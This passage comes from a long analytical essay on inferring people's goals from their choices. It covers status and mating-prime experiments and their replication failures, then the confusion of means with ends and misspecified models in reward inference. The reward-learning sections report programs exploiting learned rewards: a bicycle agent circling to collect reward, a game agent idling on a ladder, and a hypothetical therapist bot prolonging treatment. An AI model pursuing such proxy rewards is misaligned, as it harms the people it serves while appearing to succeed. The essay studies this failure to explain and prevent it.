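The men's choices fit dominance theory both times. When the men chose between treatments for 60 people with a fatal disease, the observers' status made no clear difference. The same was true in a follow-up where the patients were the men's friends, so personal stakes alone don't explain why status affected the men's other choices.

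This is the best-designed of the experiments on status and risk. Ermer and colleagues derived rival predictions and included a choice that had nothing to do with status. Prospect theory can explain why people gamble after a loss, but it doesn't predict that the observers' college will matter. The result also counts against the simplest status explanation of the young man's behavior. If men gambled to reach a fixed level of status, those who thought Princeton or Harvard students were watching should have gambled too.

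The weakness is that the samples were small. The first experiment had about 14 men in each group, so 79 percent means 11 men. In the second, Ermer and colleagues analysed this question for only 64 of the 101 men, because the effect of the observers faded as the students answered more questions. Results from samples this small can be misleading. Women in the second experiment gambled much less in front of equals, a statistically significant pattern that neither theory predicted, but it disappeared when Ermer and colleagues tested 78 more women. The men's result in that experiment was no more significant than the women's. It is more believable because it had also appeared in the first experiment, but the same researchers ran both experiments, and no real money was at stake.

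Being watched may also make men do what they think people expect of men. Grimm cites evidence in *Show What You Risk* that people have different norms of risk-taking for men and women. Such norms could explain why men and women reacted differently, but not why men gambled more in front of equals than in front of superiors.

The effect also disappeared when men could win new money instead of recovering a loss. Ermer and colleagues explain that a man who has just lost something can expect a challenge from rivals close to him in rank, whereas a man sharing in his company's profits cannot. Hill and Buss predicted almost the reverse, that people would compare themselves with others over gains but not over losses, because losses could once have threatened survival. Both teams based their predictions on evolution, and both largely found what they expected. Both could be right, since being watched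 is different from knowing what others earn. But an observer can't tell when someone will gamble for status just from knowing that people evolved to care about it.

### Thinking about a partner

To test whether mating motives affect choices, psychologists usually get some people to think about romance, using pictures or stories called *primes*, and compare their choices with those of a control group.

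*Male financial consumption is associated with higher mating intentions and mating success* summarizes a 2007 experiment in which Vladas Griskevicius and colleagues showed people photographs of the opposite sex. Men who saw attractive women said they would spend more on conspicuous products but not on inconspicuous ones. Women who saw attractive men showed no such pattern. If the result is sound, it would help an observer infer a mating motive, because the effect is confined to purchases that a potential partner might notice. The paper also describes an experiment by Margo Wilson and Martin Daly in which men who saw attractive women became more impatient for small sums of money.

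Greitemeyer, Kastenmüller and Fischer (2013) asked people to imagine and describe a perfect date with someone in a photograph, while a control group rated pictures of things such as streets. The men who imagined a date became more willing to take risks with sex and gambling. On average, they scored about 0.8 standard deviations above the men in the control group, which psychologists consider a large effect.

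In 2015 a team led by David Shanks reported eight attempts to replicate experiments of this kind, and none found the effect. *Still No Evidence that Risk-Taking and Consumer Choices can be Primed* (Shanks and Vadillo, 2019) describes several of these attempts in more detail. When the team repeated Greitemeyer's experiments on sexual risk and gambling, following the original procedure almost exactly with about three times as many people, the effect sizes fell from around 0.8 to zero.

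The largest attempt had 650 participants and a preregistered plan, which the team publicly fixed before collecting data. It tested a prediction closely tied to Kenrick's deep rationality, that thinking about romance makes men less averse to losses. Thinking about romance had no such effect at any age. Participants were averse to losses overall, so the test could detect the tendency that romance was supposed to weaken. The prime also increased people's desire for a romantic partner by 0.41 standard deviations, so it seems to have affected the motive without affecting the choices.

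### Signs of publication bias

The team also examined 43 results from 15 published papers. In an experiment with 20 people per group, a measured effect usually has to be about 0.64 or larger to be statistically significant, compared with only about 0.2 when there are 200 per group. If journals publish mainly significant results, small published experiments will report larger effects than big ones, even when the real effect is zero. The 43 results showed this pattern very clearly.

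Researchers can also produce it by trying several analyses and reporting the one that works, which is called *p-hacking*. Discover's *Reproducibility crisis the plot thickens* points out that none of this requires dishonesty. People who expect an effect can mislead themselves, and science rewards positive results.

Some of the original researchers, including Kenrick, replied in 2018 in a paper led by Jill Sundie. They argued that romantic primes depend on context, and that the replications used the wrong participants, because some were as old as 60 and some weren't heterosexual. Shanks and Vadillo answered that seven of the 15 original papers didn't mention screening for sexual orientation either. In the replications of Greitemeyer's work, 12 of 235 people identified as homosexual. Excluding them didn't change the results, and neither did excluding the older participants.

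Sundie and her co-authors also objected that the team had looked only at results the original researchers had predicted. When they included all 144 results from the same papers, the signs of bias mostly disappeared. But some of the added results came from control tasks that nobody expected romance to affect, such as judging the length of a line. Researchers have little reason to hide or adjust such results, so including them makes the whole set look less biased.

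Shanks and Vadillo use a simulation to show that a standard test can miss selective publication. Every real effect in the simulation is zero, and about 25 results kept only because they were significant are mixed with 100 unfiltered ones. The test detects the bias only 32 percent of the time. When they analyze the 144 actual results with a method that allows for selective publication, the average effect falls from 0.24 to 0.12. That is still above zero, so the evidence of bias doesn't prove that romance never changes a choice. But the average covers such different tasks that it is hard to say what it measures.

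Sundie and her co-authors found support for the original claims in a *p-curve* analysis, which checks whether significant results are as strong as they should be if the effects are real. The same analysis estimated the experiments' power, their chance of reaching significance, at only 37 percent. Five such experiments would all reach significance less than 1 percent of the time, yet nearly all the published ones did. Shanks and Vadillo removed six results from a type of test that doesn't suit the method and put the power at 22 percent. An independent analysis, Replication Index's *Replicability Report No.2* (2016), had already found similar problems.

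The critics have the stronger case. Sundie and her co-authors show that the replications were imperfect, but their argument that context matters relies largely on published effects that the replications failed to find. In one preregistered experiment, however, Chiou, Wu and Cheng (2017) found that pictures of the opposite sex affected men's self-control, generosity and honesty, but not women's. That is a reason to keep testing mating primes, though it doesn't support the claims about gambling and showy spending.

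### Studies since the dispute

Some later experiments do report effects on financial choices. In *The Effectiveness of Mating Induction on Men’s Financial Risk-Taking*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) found in two experiments that thinking about mating made young men take more financial risks, but only if they had never been in a committed relationship. This result loosely resembles the threshold model, although that model concerns whether a man has a partner now, not whether he has ever had one. Dividing people into subgroups gives researchers more chances to find an effect by chance. The second experiment makes a chance result less likely, but the finding still needs a large preregistered test by another team.

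He (2020) proposes a different effect, that an interest in short-term mating weakens people's preference for keeping things as they are, regardless of risk. If so, some apparent risk-taking in earlier studies may have reflected a taste for change. The young man's venture is both riskier and newer than a steady job, so an observer would have trouble telling a taste for risk from a taste for change in his case as well.

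Replications have given little support to related claims about luxury goods. Wang and Griskevicius (2014) argued that women use luxury products to show rivals that their partners are devoted to them. Tunca and Yanar (2020) repeated one of their studies and found a small effect in the opposite direction. Participants assumed that the partner of a woman with designer products had helped to pay for them, but not that he was more devoted. Another well-known experiment found that people attribute higher status to buyers of larger products, with a very large effect size of 1.49. When Tunca, Ziano and Wenting repeated it with 415 people (*Super-Size Me*), they found no significant effect.

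A related theory holds that reminders of death make people who grew up poor more likely to take risks and choose immediate rewards. PsyPost's *New psychology research challenges influential theory linking childhood poverty to risk taking* describes a preregistered study in which the main findings did not replicate, though younger people from poorer homes slightly preferred immediate rewards.

Other studies did not use primes. Two studies in the doctoral thesis *Risk, reproducibility, and reproduction* found that conspicuous consumption was especially common among single men. Mating motives would explain that, but single men may also differ from married men in age, income or how much money they have left after paying for children. In *Single-dose testosterone administration increases men's preference for status goods*, Nave, Nadler and colleagues (2018) gave men testosterone. Their result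 links the hormone to a taste for status goods, but it doesn't show why any particular man bought an expensive watch.

Even Collins, who has argued that behavioural economists overlook status and mating motives, has become more cautious about the evidence. In *Please not another bias*, he returns to his earlier argument that a man driving a Ferrari may not be making a mistake, because men can gain enormously in evolutionary terms by taking risks. He still accepts the reasoning, but says the case becomes "shaky" when he tries to add scientific studies to it, and he names one he would no longer cite.

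### Telling a status motive from an error

An observer can learn most from situations where a motive and an error lead to different choices. *Developmental risk sensitivity theory* gives an example. If children take risks to improve their position, those with few resources should gamble for large prizes, which could change their position, and take the sure thing when prizes are small. Children with plenty should do the reverse, because losing a small prize would matter little to them and they don't need a large one. Prospect theory predicts the same pattern for both groups. A difference between the groups would therefore support the motive, but evidence that poor children sometimes gamble would not.

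Even a well-replicated difference between groups wouldn't show what one person wants. In Ermer and colleagues' first experiment, about a fifth of the men in front of equals still played safe, and more than a quarter of those in front of lower-status observers gambled. Someone trying to understand the young man has to vary the choices he is offered, not only compare him with other men.

Suppose he chose the venture over the job. The observer could offer him the same choice again, on the condition that nobody ever learns how much he earns and he can't spend the money on anything other people would see. In a separate test, the observer could explain the true odds of the public venture and make sure he understands them.

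| Why he chose the venture | If his earnings stay secret | If he learns the true odds |
|---|---|---|
| He wants status | Job | Venture |
| He overestimates his chances | Venture | Job |
| He enjoys risk | Venture | Venture |

These predictions are simplified. He might both want status and overestimate his chances, in which case either change could send him back to the job. He might also want visible wealth for a reason other than status, such as reassuring his parents. But the two tests together distinguish between explanations that his original choice could not. If he wants status, they still won't show whether he wants it for its own sake or to find a partner.

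## Mistaking a means for an end

Anyone who wants to help the young man needs to know why he wants status. If he wants it to find a partner, introducing him to people might be more useful than helping him get rich.

### Ninety-nine dull days

Steinhardt and Evans give an extreme example of how easily an observer can miss what an activity is for. Someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. An observer who thinks this person enjoys boring tasks will predict 99 of the 100 days correctly. An observer who understands the plan perfectly will predict only one more day correctly, so a small mistake can erase that advantage.

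Suppose the second observer knows about the goal but thinks it takes only 97 days of work. This observer wrongly expects the person to finish on day 98, and again on day 99. The observer with the false explanation has now been right on 99 days, compared with 98 for the second observer. If both observers give each prediction a probability of 99 percent, and the two explanations seemed equally likely at the start, then by Bayes' theorem the false explanation is now 99 times as probable as the nearly correct one.

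One objection is that people working towards a goal behave differently in small ways from people who value the activity itself. A student preparing for a test will skip the chapters that aren't on the syllabus, while someone who loves the subject might read them. Such details could lead us back to the true explanation. Steinhardt and Evans think this is reasonable, but they point to a case where similar hopes failed. Linguists hold that sentences are built like trees, with phrases inside phrases. But when Steinhardt and Evans wrote, the programs that best predicted the next word mostly treated a sentence as a string of words, and programs that assumed trees did worse. The tree structure seems to have mattered only in uncommon sentences, and a person's plan may similarly show in their behavior only on uncommon days.

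Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving extra weight to predictions closely tied to the goal, such as the one for day 100. That would work here, but the observer has to suspect what the goal is before knowing which day matters.

The false explanation predicts the wrong behavior when a shortcut to the goal appears. An observer who thinks the person loves boring tasks expects them to carry on as before, but they take the shortcut. Offering a shortcut is therefore a good test, and watching the person for 100 days without one doesn't provide the same evidence.

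### Why short records hide long plans

Observers rarely watch one person for 100 days. Internet companies have far more short records of many people, which economists call *repeated cross-section data*, than long records of one person, which they call *panel data*. Economists have long known that it is hard to learn about individuals from cross-sections. Steinhardt and Evans illustrate this with opinion polls that question different people each time. If a candidate gains two points after a speech, 2 percent of voters may have switched to her, or 6 percent may have switched to her and 4 percent away.

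Plans disappear from the data in the same way. If 1,000 people follow the 100-day plan from different start dates, and the observer sees one day from each, about 990 will be doing the boring task and 10 will be achieving the goal. The observer would see the same thing if 990 people enjoyed boring tasks and the other 10 had different tastes. Nothing in the data connects the task to the goal, because each person appears only once.

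Long records can also mislead if they always leave out the same things. A company may know that a student read course notes online most evenings for a year, but have little record of the exam or the internship the student got by passing it. Collecting more years of browsing data would not help much, because the reading was a means to ends that mostly happened offline.

### Reward and value

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies the consequences of this mistake. It describes an assistant that sees a woman choose vegetables over ice cream. If she prefers their taste, the assistant should cook vegetables more often. But if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

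The wrong guess does limited harm here, since a woman who eats more vegetables than she would like at least stays healthy. But Marklund and colleagues show that in other cases a helper that pursues the means can produce the worst possible result, even though people value the means because it leads to something good.

Their argument depends on the difference between a situation's *reward*, which is how good it is in itself, and its *value*, which also counts what it is likely to lead to, assuming good choices from then on. Van Roy's Stanford lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), use chess as an example. For a player who only cares about winning, a won game has a reward of 1, a lost game −1, and every other position 0. Being a queen ahead therefore has no reward, but it has a high value because it usually leads to a win.

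Marklund and colleagues then construct a world with just three situations. A freelancer's working life fits it well:

- *Waiting* for a job has a reward of 0. At each step, a job arrives with a small probability ε.
- *Working* is tedious and has a reward of −1. The freelancer can finish the job and move on, or keep working on it.
- *Getting paid* has a large reward, *M*. It lasts one step, and then the freelancer is waiting again.

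The best policy is to take every job and finish it. Suppose ε is 1/15 and *M* is 20. On average, the freelancer waits 15 steps, works for one and gets paid in the next. That brings in 19 units every 17 steps, or about 1.12 per step.

Total reward over an endless future would be infinite, so Marklund and colleagues measure a situation's value by how far ahead of the long-run average reward it puts someone. If waiting has a value of zero, working has a value of 16.8, because someone who already has a job avoids an average wait of 15 steps, each worth the average reward of 1.12. Getting paid has a value of 18.9, which is the payment of 20 minus the average reward of 1.12 for one step.

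A helper confuses reward with value if the reward function it uses is a mixture of the two:

$$\hat r(s) = (1-w)\,r(s) + w\,V(s)$$

Here $r(s)$ is the true reward of situation *s*, $V(s)$ is its value, and *w* is the degree of confusion, which is more than 0 and at most 1. Adding the same amount to every score makes no difference to what the helper does. With *w* at 0.15, the scores are:

| Situation | True reward | Value | Mixture |
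|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Working | −1 | 16.8 | 1.7 |
| Getting paid | 20 | 18.9 | 19.8 |

The scores for waiting and getting paid have hardly changed, but work now looks mildly pleasant. The mixture averages 1.3 per step if the freelancer finishes every job, because most steps are still spent waiting, and 1.7 if the freelancer never finishes. A helper that maximizes the mixture will therefore keep the freelancer at the same tedious job forever. The true reward is then −1 at every step, the lowest possible in this world.

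### How slight a confusion is enough

With *w* at 0.10, the same helper would behave perfectly, because work would score only 0.8 per step and finishing every job would average 1.2. At about 0.13, the helper switches directly from the best policy to the worst.

Marklund and colleagues prove that, however small the confusion *w* is, the helper gets stuck if the wait is long enough and the payment large enough. Their proof covers any case in which ε is below *w*/3 and *M* is above 9/*w*². For a confusion of 1 percent, that means a job arrives less than once in 300 steps and pays more than 90,000 times what a step of work costs. These limits are much stricter than necessary. When ε is small and *M* is large, the helper gets stuck once *w* is greater than roughly ε + 1/*M*, so a 1 percent confusion is enough if a job arrives once in 200 steps and pays 1,000 times the cost of a step.

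Even when the confusion is only a slight share of the mixture, it can make the helper seek out something unpleasant. Work has a value close to *M*, so even 1 percent of that value can be large compared with the unpleasantness of working.

Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble in other settings where situations with a high reward can't occur often, but some situations with a high value and a low reward can. The student who studies for a test fits this description, since the test comes once and studying is possible every night. The woman who eats vegetables doesn't fit it well, because she can enjoy good health every day, and eating more vegetables doesn't postpone it.

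The theorem covers only the three-situation world. Marklund and colleagues say their definition of confusion is probably too strict for real cases, where a learned reward function is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. They leave a more general result to later work.

### Where the confusion comes from

Sometimes programmers create the problem themselves. In a 1998 experiment, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle received a reward for moving closer to its destination. It learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward again and again without arriving. Such rewards are popular because they help a program learn faster, and in 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to use them without changing which policy is best. Their method subtracts as much reward for moving away from the goal as it adds for moving towards it, apart from any discounting, so riding in circles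 gains nothing.

A program can also learn from people to mistake a means for an end. In a common method, people watch pairs of short clips and choose the one they prefer from each pair. The program assumes they add up the rewards within each clip. But people also care about where a clip ends. They will prefer a clip in which a robot approaches a treasure to one in which it wanders away, even if the robot reaches the treasure in neither.

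Marklund and colleagues work out what the program learns if people judge clips by the rewards they contain plus the value of the final situation. In the simplest case, both clips show a single step from the same starting point, so people choose by the value of where each step leads. The program attributes their choice to reward. Given unlimited comparisons that link all the situations, it learns the value function instead of the reward function, which is complete confusion (*w* = 1). With *w* = 1 and ε = 1/15, the freelancer's helper gets stuck whenever a payment is more than about 1.08 times the cost of the work, and a payment below the cost wouldn't be worth working for anyway. Longer clips lead the program to learn a mixture of reward and value.

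Something like this happened in a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, who used learned reward functions to train programs to play video games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to get a key. The program climbed to the top rung and stayed there. According to Marklund and colleagues, getting the key ends the game, so the program could collect the key only once but could stand on the ladder indefinitely.

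Marklund and colleagues also imagine an automated therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists often ask a patient to resist a compulsion, such as washing their hands, for a minute at first and then for longer. A program that learned from transcripts of these sessions might treat each short success as good in itself. Since a cured patient stops coming, the program could score highest by asking for one-minute successes indefinitely. The company would presumably notice and correct this, but they point out that the program might then get stuck on some other intermediate step.

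### Learning the means and the end separately

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a more general solution. Their program learns a reward function and a value function at the same time, and scores a clip of *T* steps as

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)$$

The sum covers the rewards of the situations $s_t$ and actions $a_t$ within the clip, and $V(s_T)$ is the value the person attaches to the final situation. The program uses only $r$ to set its goals.

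A program can still infer what someone wants when this value is wrong. Suppose someone wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right of a grid, and wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left edge will reappear on the right. They will prefer clips of the robot going left. A program that assumes they know the layout may infer that they want something on the left. A program that learns *V* separately can attribute the preference to what they expect to happen next.

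Marklund and Van Roy tested this with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 25-square grid. One believed the robot could pass through walls. The two made different choices, but the program inferred the same goal from both. It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The test was favourable because the simulated people chose by exactly the formula the program assumed, which real people may not do.

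The program learned faster when both clips ended on the same square. Whatever the person expects to happen next is then the same for both, so it can't affect their choice. A teacher could use the same idea to find out whether a student enjoys studying, by offering two routes to the same mark, one with more studying. A student who only wants the mark will take the route with less.

### Taking away the end

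In an *outcome devaluation* test, psychologists leave the means in place, make the supposed end worthless, and see whether the behaviour stops.

The psychologists Adams and Dickinson developed the test with rats (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018, *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*). Hungry rats learned to press a lever for food pellets. In one version, experimenters then gave them pellets together with a drug that made them sick, which put them off the food. When the rats returned to the lever, they could still press it, but no pellets came out. The experimenters withheld the pellets because a rat that tasted another one could learn afresh that pressing was no longer worthwhile. Without pellets, any change in the rat's behaviour had to come from what it already knew.

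After moderate training, the rats pressed less for the spoiled food than for food they still wanted, so they had been pressing to get the food. After much longer training, they kept pressing for food they would have refused to eat. Psychologists call this a *habit*, meaning that the sight of the lever triggers the press, whatever the result.

Researchers have had trouble repeating this in people. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for two snacks, then let them eat one of the snacks until they were tired of it. People who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing. De Wit and her colleagues then tried five times to produce habits through extra training, twice with Tricomi's own task, and failed each time. In one attempt, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their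 wrists. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students. Students with 33 rounds of practice per signal were no more likely to keep protecting the safe wrist than those with two.

Two other teams also found that extra training made no difference in Tricomi's task. But they noticed that most people in both groups kept pressing for the snack they were tired of, and suggested that one day was enough to form a habit.

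*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) offers the simpler explanation that many of these people still wanted the snack, since they would receive it after the experiment and could eat it when they were hungry again. In a similar study, smokers who had just smoked as much as they wanted kept working for cigarettes, knowing they would want them later.

To avoid this problem, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues used money. Their 107 students pressed keys to collect pictures of gold bars and diamonds, both of which increased their pay. After one or three days of training, the students learned from a message that one of the two would now reduce their pay. They pressed far less for that picture, whether they had trained for one day or three. A statistical analysis sorted them into 71 who changed their behaviour a lot and 36 who changed it less. Those who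 changed a lot included 56 percent of the students who had trained for one day and 77 percent of those who had trained for three, whereas a theory of habits would predict that more training makes people less flexible.

People who disliked the devalued outcome less also changed their behaviour less, both in this experiment and in the data from the two earlier teams. The correlations were only 0.20 to 0.32, which leaves most of the differences between people unexplained. The experiment also had no comparison group that used food, and losing money is not the same as being full. Still, the experiment shows that researchers have to check whether each person has stopped wanting the outcome before calling their behaviour a habit.

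People do form habits, but they can usually override them if they have time. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, a 2025 study, well-practised people drifted towards the practised response when they answered within about a second, but the effect had largely gone when they took two and a half to three seconds. Laboratory training may also be too brief. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) points out that everyday habits take weeks or months to form. Someone's evening routine might therefore be a habit in the rats' sense, but habit is a less likely explanation for a decision they have thought about for a month, such as turning down a job.

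### When the behaviour doesn't stop

Someone may carry on with a means after its end has become worthless. Suppose a student hears that a test has been cancelled but keeps studying every night. Studying may have become a habit, or the student may have come to enjoy the subject, so that the means has become an end. The student may also not believe the news, or may need the same knowledge for another test.

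A helper should respond differently in each case. A student who studies out of habit might be glad of a reminder that the evenings are free, while one who enjoys the subject would like more books. An observer can try to tell the two apart by disrupting the habit. If the library closes, a habit that depends on the usual desk should weaken, but a student who loves the subject will look for another place to read.

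The observer could test the young man in a similar way. If he wanted status only to find a partner, he should care less about it once he has found one. If he keeps chasing promotions, he may have wanted status for its own sake from the beginning, or learned to along the way. He may also think he needs status to keep his partner, in which case it is still a means to an end.

A person may not value a behaviour even if it survives every such test. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available. He may be in denial about the danger or expect to relapse whatever he did. The assumption that Bob values smoking correctly predicts his behaviour in many situations, including many that an experimenter could set up. Most people would still say that an assistant shouldn't offer him cigarettes at random moments. They base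 that judgement on what they know about addiction, which Steinhardt and Evans doubt is easy to turn into a formal assumption for a program.

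## How far a wrong model of the person distorts the inferred objective

Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs apply to an observer who assumes nothing about how people choose. Real observers make many assumptions, and some are wrong. The objective they infer may be nearly right or completely wrong, depending on which assumptions are mistaken.

Suppose an actor often has to choose between a stage role that pays 24 and an advertisement that pays 30. Only the stage role brings prestige, and she takes it 80 percent of the time.

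Suppose she follows the Boltzmann rule, but the observer thinks she cares only about pay. With two options, the rule makes the logarithm of the odds equal to β times the difference in value. Her odds of taking the stage role are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, so

$$\beta\,(24 - 30) = 1.39, \qquad \beta \approx -0.23$$

A negative β would mean that she is trying to earn less. The rule normally requires β to be zero or more, so the best fit is zero. The observer then mistakes her purposeful choices for random ones, as with the young man's venture.

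A second observer adds prestige to the model and supposes that it is worth *s* units of pay. The equation becomes

$$\beta\,(24 + s - 30) = \beta\,(s - 6) = 1.39$$

This doesn't settle what prestige is worth to her. If *s* is 7, β is 1.39, and she chooses carefully between two jobs she finds almost equally good. If *s* is 20, β is 0.10, and she chooses carelessly but cares a great deal about prestige. But suppose she takes each job half the time when the advertisement pays 10 more. The two jobs must then be equally good to her, so *s* is 10, and the first equation gives a β of about 0.35.

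The second observer can now predict that she will take the stage role a third of the time if the advertisement pays 12 more. The first observer, using a β of −0.23, would predict 94 percent.

The second observer succeeded because prestige was among the candidates and the choice rule was right. Otherwise *s* might measure something else. If the theatre is also closer to her home, *s* includes the appeal of the shorter journey. If her agent always mentions the stage role first and she tends to accept the first offer she hears, *s* includes that bias too.

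### A low β as a warning

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studies the first observer's problem in robots. In one example, a person pushes a robot arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table. The robot has a list of things the person might care about, but distance from the table isn't on it.

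A standard Bayesian method doesn't solve this problem, even though it tracks uncertainty. It divides all the probability among the candidate objectives on the list, so the robot can become confident in one when none is right. Bobu and colleagues' robot estimates β along with the objective. β will be high for a candidate that explains the push well. If β is low for all of them, the robot treats this as a sign that its list is incomplete.

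The robot can then learn less from a push it doesn't understand. In an earlier version of the work, *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), this greatly reduced what the robot mistakenly learned from irrelevant pushes, and the robot still learned well from relevant ones. The method doesn't identify what is missing from the list.

A low β could also mean that the person really is careless, and an observer might be able to tell from the choices. If the actor took the stage role 80 times out of 100, she was almost certainly not choosing at random, because a random chooser would do that less than once in a billion sets of 100 choices. When the best-fitting β is zero but the choices follow a clear pattern, the model is missing something.

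The warning can also fail to appear. Bobu and colleagues point out that a robot may explain a push fairly well with the wrong candidate and attribute the rest to slight noise. This becomes more likely as the list of candidates grows. For example, an observer who has thought of travel time but not prestige could explain the actor's choices perfectly if the theatre is always nearer. To discover the mistake, the observer would need to see her choose when the advertisement is nearer. Bobu and colleagues likewise expect robots to need input from people that is varied enough that no wrong candidate can explain all of it. They tested their method only on arm movements with short lists of candidates.

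### Options the person never had

An observer can also be wrong about what the person had to choose from. Suppose an actor takes either a prestigious stage role or a better-paid advertisement, but 80 percent of the time the advertiser has already hired someone else. She takes the advertisement whenever she can get it. An observer who thinks both jobs are always open sees her take the stage role 80 percent of the time and concludes that she values prestige, even though she has never given up any pay for it.

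If the advertisements paying 10 more were open half the time, that would also explain the second observation. The observer would still calculate that *s* is 10 and β is 0.35, and neither value would look suspicious.

Skalse and Abate report that *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) showed that being wrong about the options a person chose from can be catastrophic. The paper uses Jeon and colleagues' framework, in which the observer often has to imagine those options.

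Overlooking an option can distort the inference less than assuming one that the actor doesn't have. Under the Boltzmann rule, the odds between two jobs don't depend on what else is available. If the actor sometimes takes a third job that the observer doesn't know about, the observer can still infer *s* and β correctly from her choices between the other two. This no longer holds if the actor doesn't follow the rule.

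### Errors that the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate asked more generally which mistakes an observer can afford to make. In the framework of Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a person with a true reward function *R*\* behaves according to some process *g*, and the observer believes the process is *f*. Given unlimited data, the observer finds a reward function $R_H$ that would have produced the same behaviour under *f*:

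$$f(R_H) = g(R^*)$$

The observer's model is robust to the difference between *f* and *g* if $R_H$ is always close enough to *R*\*. "Close enough" could mean that the two reward functions have the same best policy, or that they rank every policy in the same order. The second standard is stricter, and it matters when the best policy isn't available.

They applied these standards to perfect choice, the Boltzmann rule and a third common model called *maximal causal entropy*. Under this last model, a person gets a bonus for keeping their actions unpredictable, which discourages plans that one slip would ruin. For example, they may take a direct train instead of a slightly faster route with several connections. Skalse and Abate proved the following:

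| Observer's model | Errors that still give the right best policy | Errors that still give the right ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | None | None |
| Boltzmann rule | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often | A wrong β |
| Maximal causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong size of bonus |

If the observer only needs to know the best policy, the Boltzmann rule therefore works whatever the proportions of people's mistakes, as long as the best action in each situation is also the most common one. Alice, who kept putting off her paper, doesn't meet this condition. On day one the best action was to start work, but she was more likely to wait.

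Suppose the observer assumes that the actor's β is 1 when it is really 0.35. If the observer estimates the values of both pay and prestige, they will conclude that a unit of pay is worth 0.35 to her and prestige is worth 3.5. Prestige is still worth ten units of pay, so the mistake does no harm. But if the observer fixes the value of a unit of pay at 1, they will infer from the actor's first set of choices that prestige is worth only 7.4. They would then expect her to take the stage role about 7 percent of the time when the advertisement pays 10 more, although she does so half the time.

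### A slightly wrong discount rate

Most models also include a discount factor, γ, and estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely. Skalse and Abate prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that any error in γ, however small, can badly mislead an observer.

Their proof relies on the fact that an observer can often move rewards between now and later without changing what the person should do. Suppose the actor can start work immediately or train for a year first. Her real γ is 0.90, but the observer thinks it is 0.92. From her choices, the observer works out that training is better for her by 1 unit. Here are two reward functions that would explain this:

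| Explanation | Effect now | Effect next year | Total if γ is 0.92 | Total if γ is 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She enjoys training | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Training is a costly investment | −91 | +100 | +1 | −1 |

The observer can't tell these explanations apart because they make the same prediction when γ is 0.92. But their predictions differ when γ is 0.90. A helper who used the second explanation with the person's real discount factor would advise her not to train.

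A smaller error in γ has the same effect if the rewards are larger. If the observer thought γ was 0.901, rewards of −1,801 now and 2,000 next year would also total +1, but at her real γ of 0.90 they would total −1. Using the wrong γ consistently doesn't help, because her real wants might add up differently at 0.90.

Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and for most pairs it is about 0.5. They prove that an observer with the wrong γ can't guarantee an error below 0.5, which is about the error expected from picking a reward function at random. The theorem covers all three standard models and any environment in which actions make a difference.

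They prove the same thing for mistakes about what actions lead to. In one example, people move around a grid where the ground is either firm or slippery. On slippery ground, someone who tries to go right is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. Suppose one person gets 1 unit for each of these moves, while another gets −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both get 1 on average from trying to go right, so they may behave identically on slippery ground. On firm ground, trying to go right always takes them straight right, so the first would want to do it and the second would not. An observer who wrongly thinks the ground is firm will therefore be wrong about what one of them wants. The same problem arises when the person, rather than the observer, is wrong about the ground, as with the closed café.

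These are worst cases. The explanation with the large cost and gain looks contrived, and an observer who knew roughly what training costs would reject it. Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out such reward functions could avoid the problem, but warn against ruling out the true one.

An ordinary error in the discount factor γ can still substantially distort the inferred value of a distant reward. Suppose someone is only just willing to give up 10 units now for a benefit in 30 years. If their γ is 0.95 a year, the benefit must be worth about 47 units to them when it arrives. An observer who thinks γ is 0.96 will infer a value of about 34.

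### When a small error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, although their first theorem is also discouraging. It applies when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, such as the settings of a dial. For any behavior the observer sees and any model they use, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is very far from the one the observer infers.

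In a simple example, someone sets a dial anywhere between 0 and 1. A number θ describes what they want, with θ near 0 if they like low settings and near 1 if they like high ones. The observer sees them choose 1 and infers that θ is near 1. But the person may like low settings and also have an enormous irrational fondness for a tiny part of the dial around 1. The inference would then be wrong, even though the observer's model is almost right about their behaviour across the whole dial.

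Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen in practice, because the person's quirk has to be at exactly the setting the observer happened to see. They then prove that the error stays under control if the model meets a condition called *strong log-concavity*:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

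- $\tilde\theta$ is the reward the observer infers, and $\theta^*$ is the true one. Each can be a single number or a list of numbers, and the left side is the average squared distance between them.
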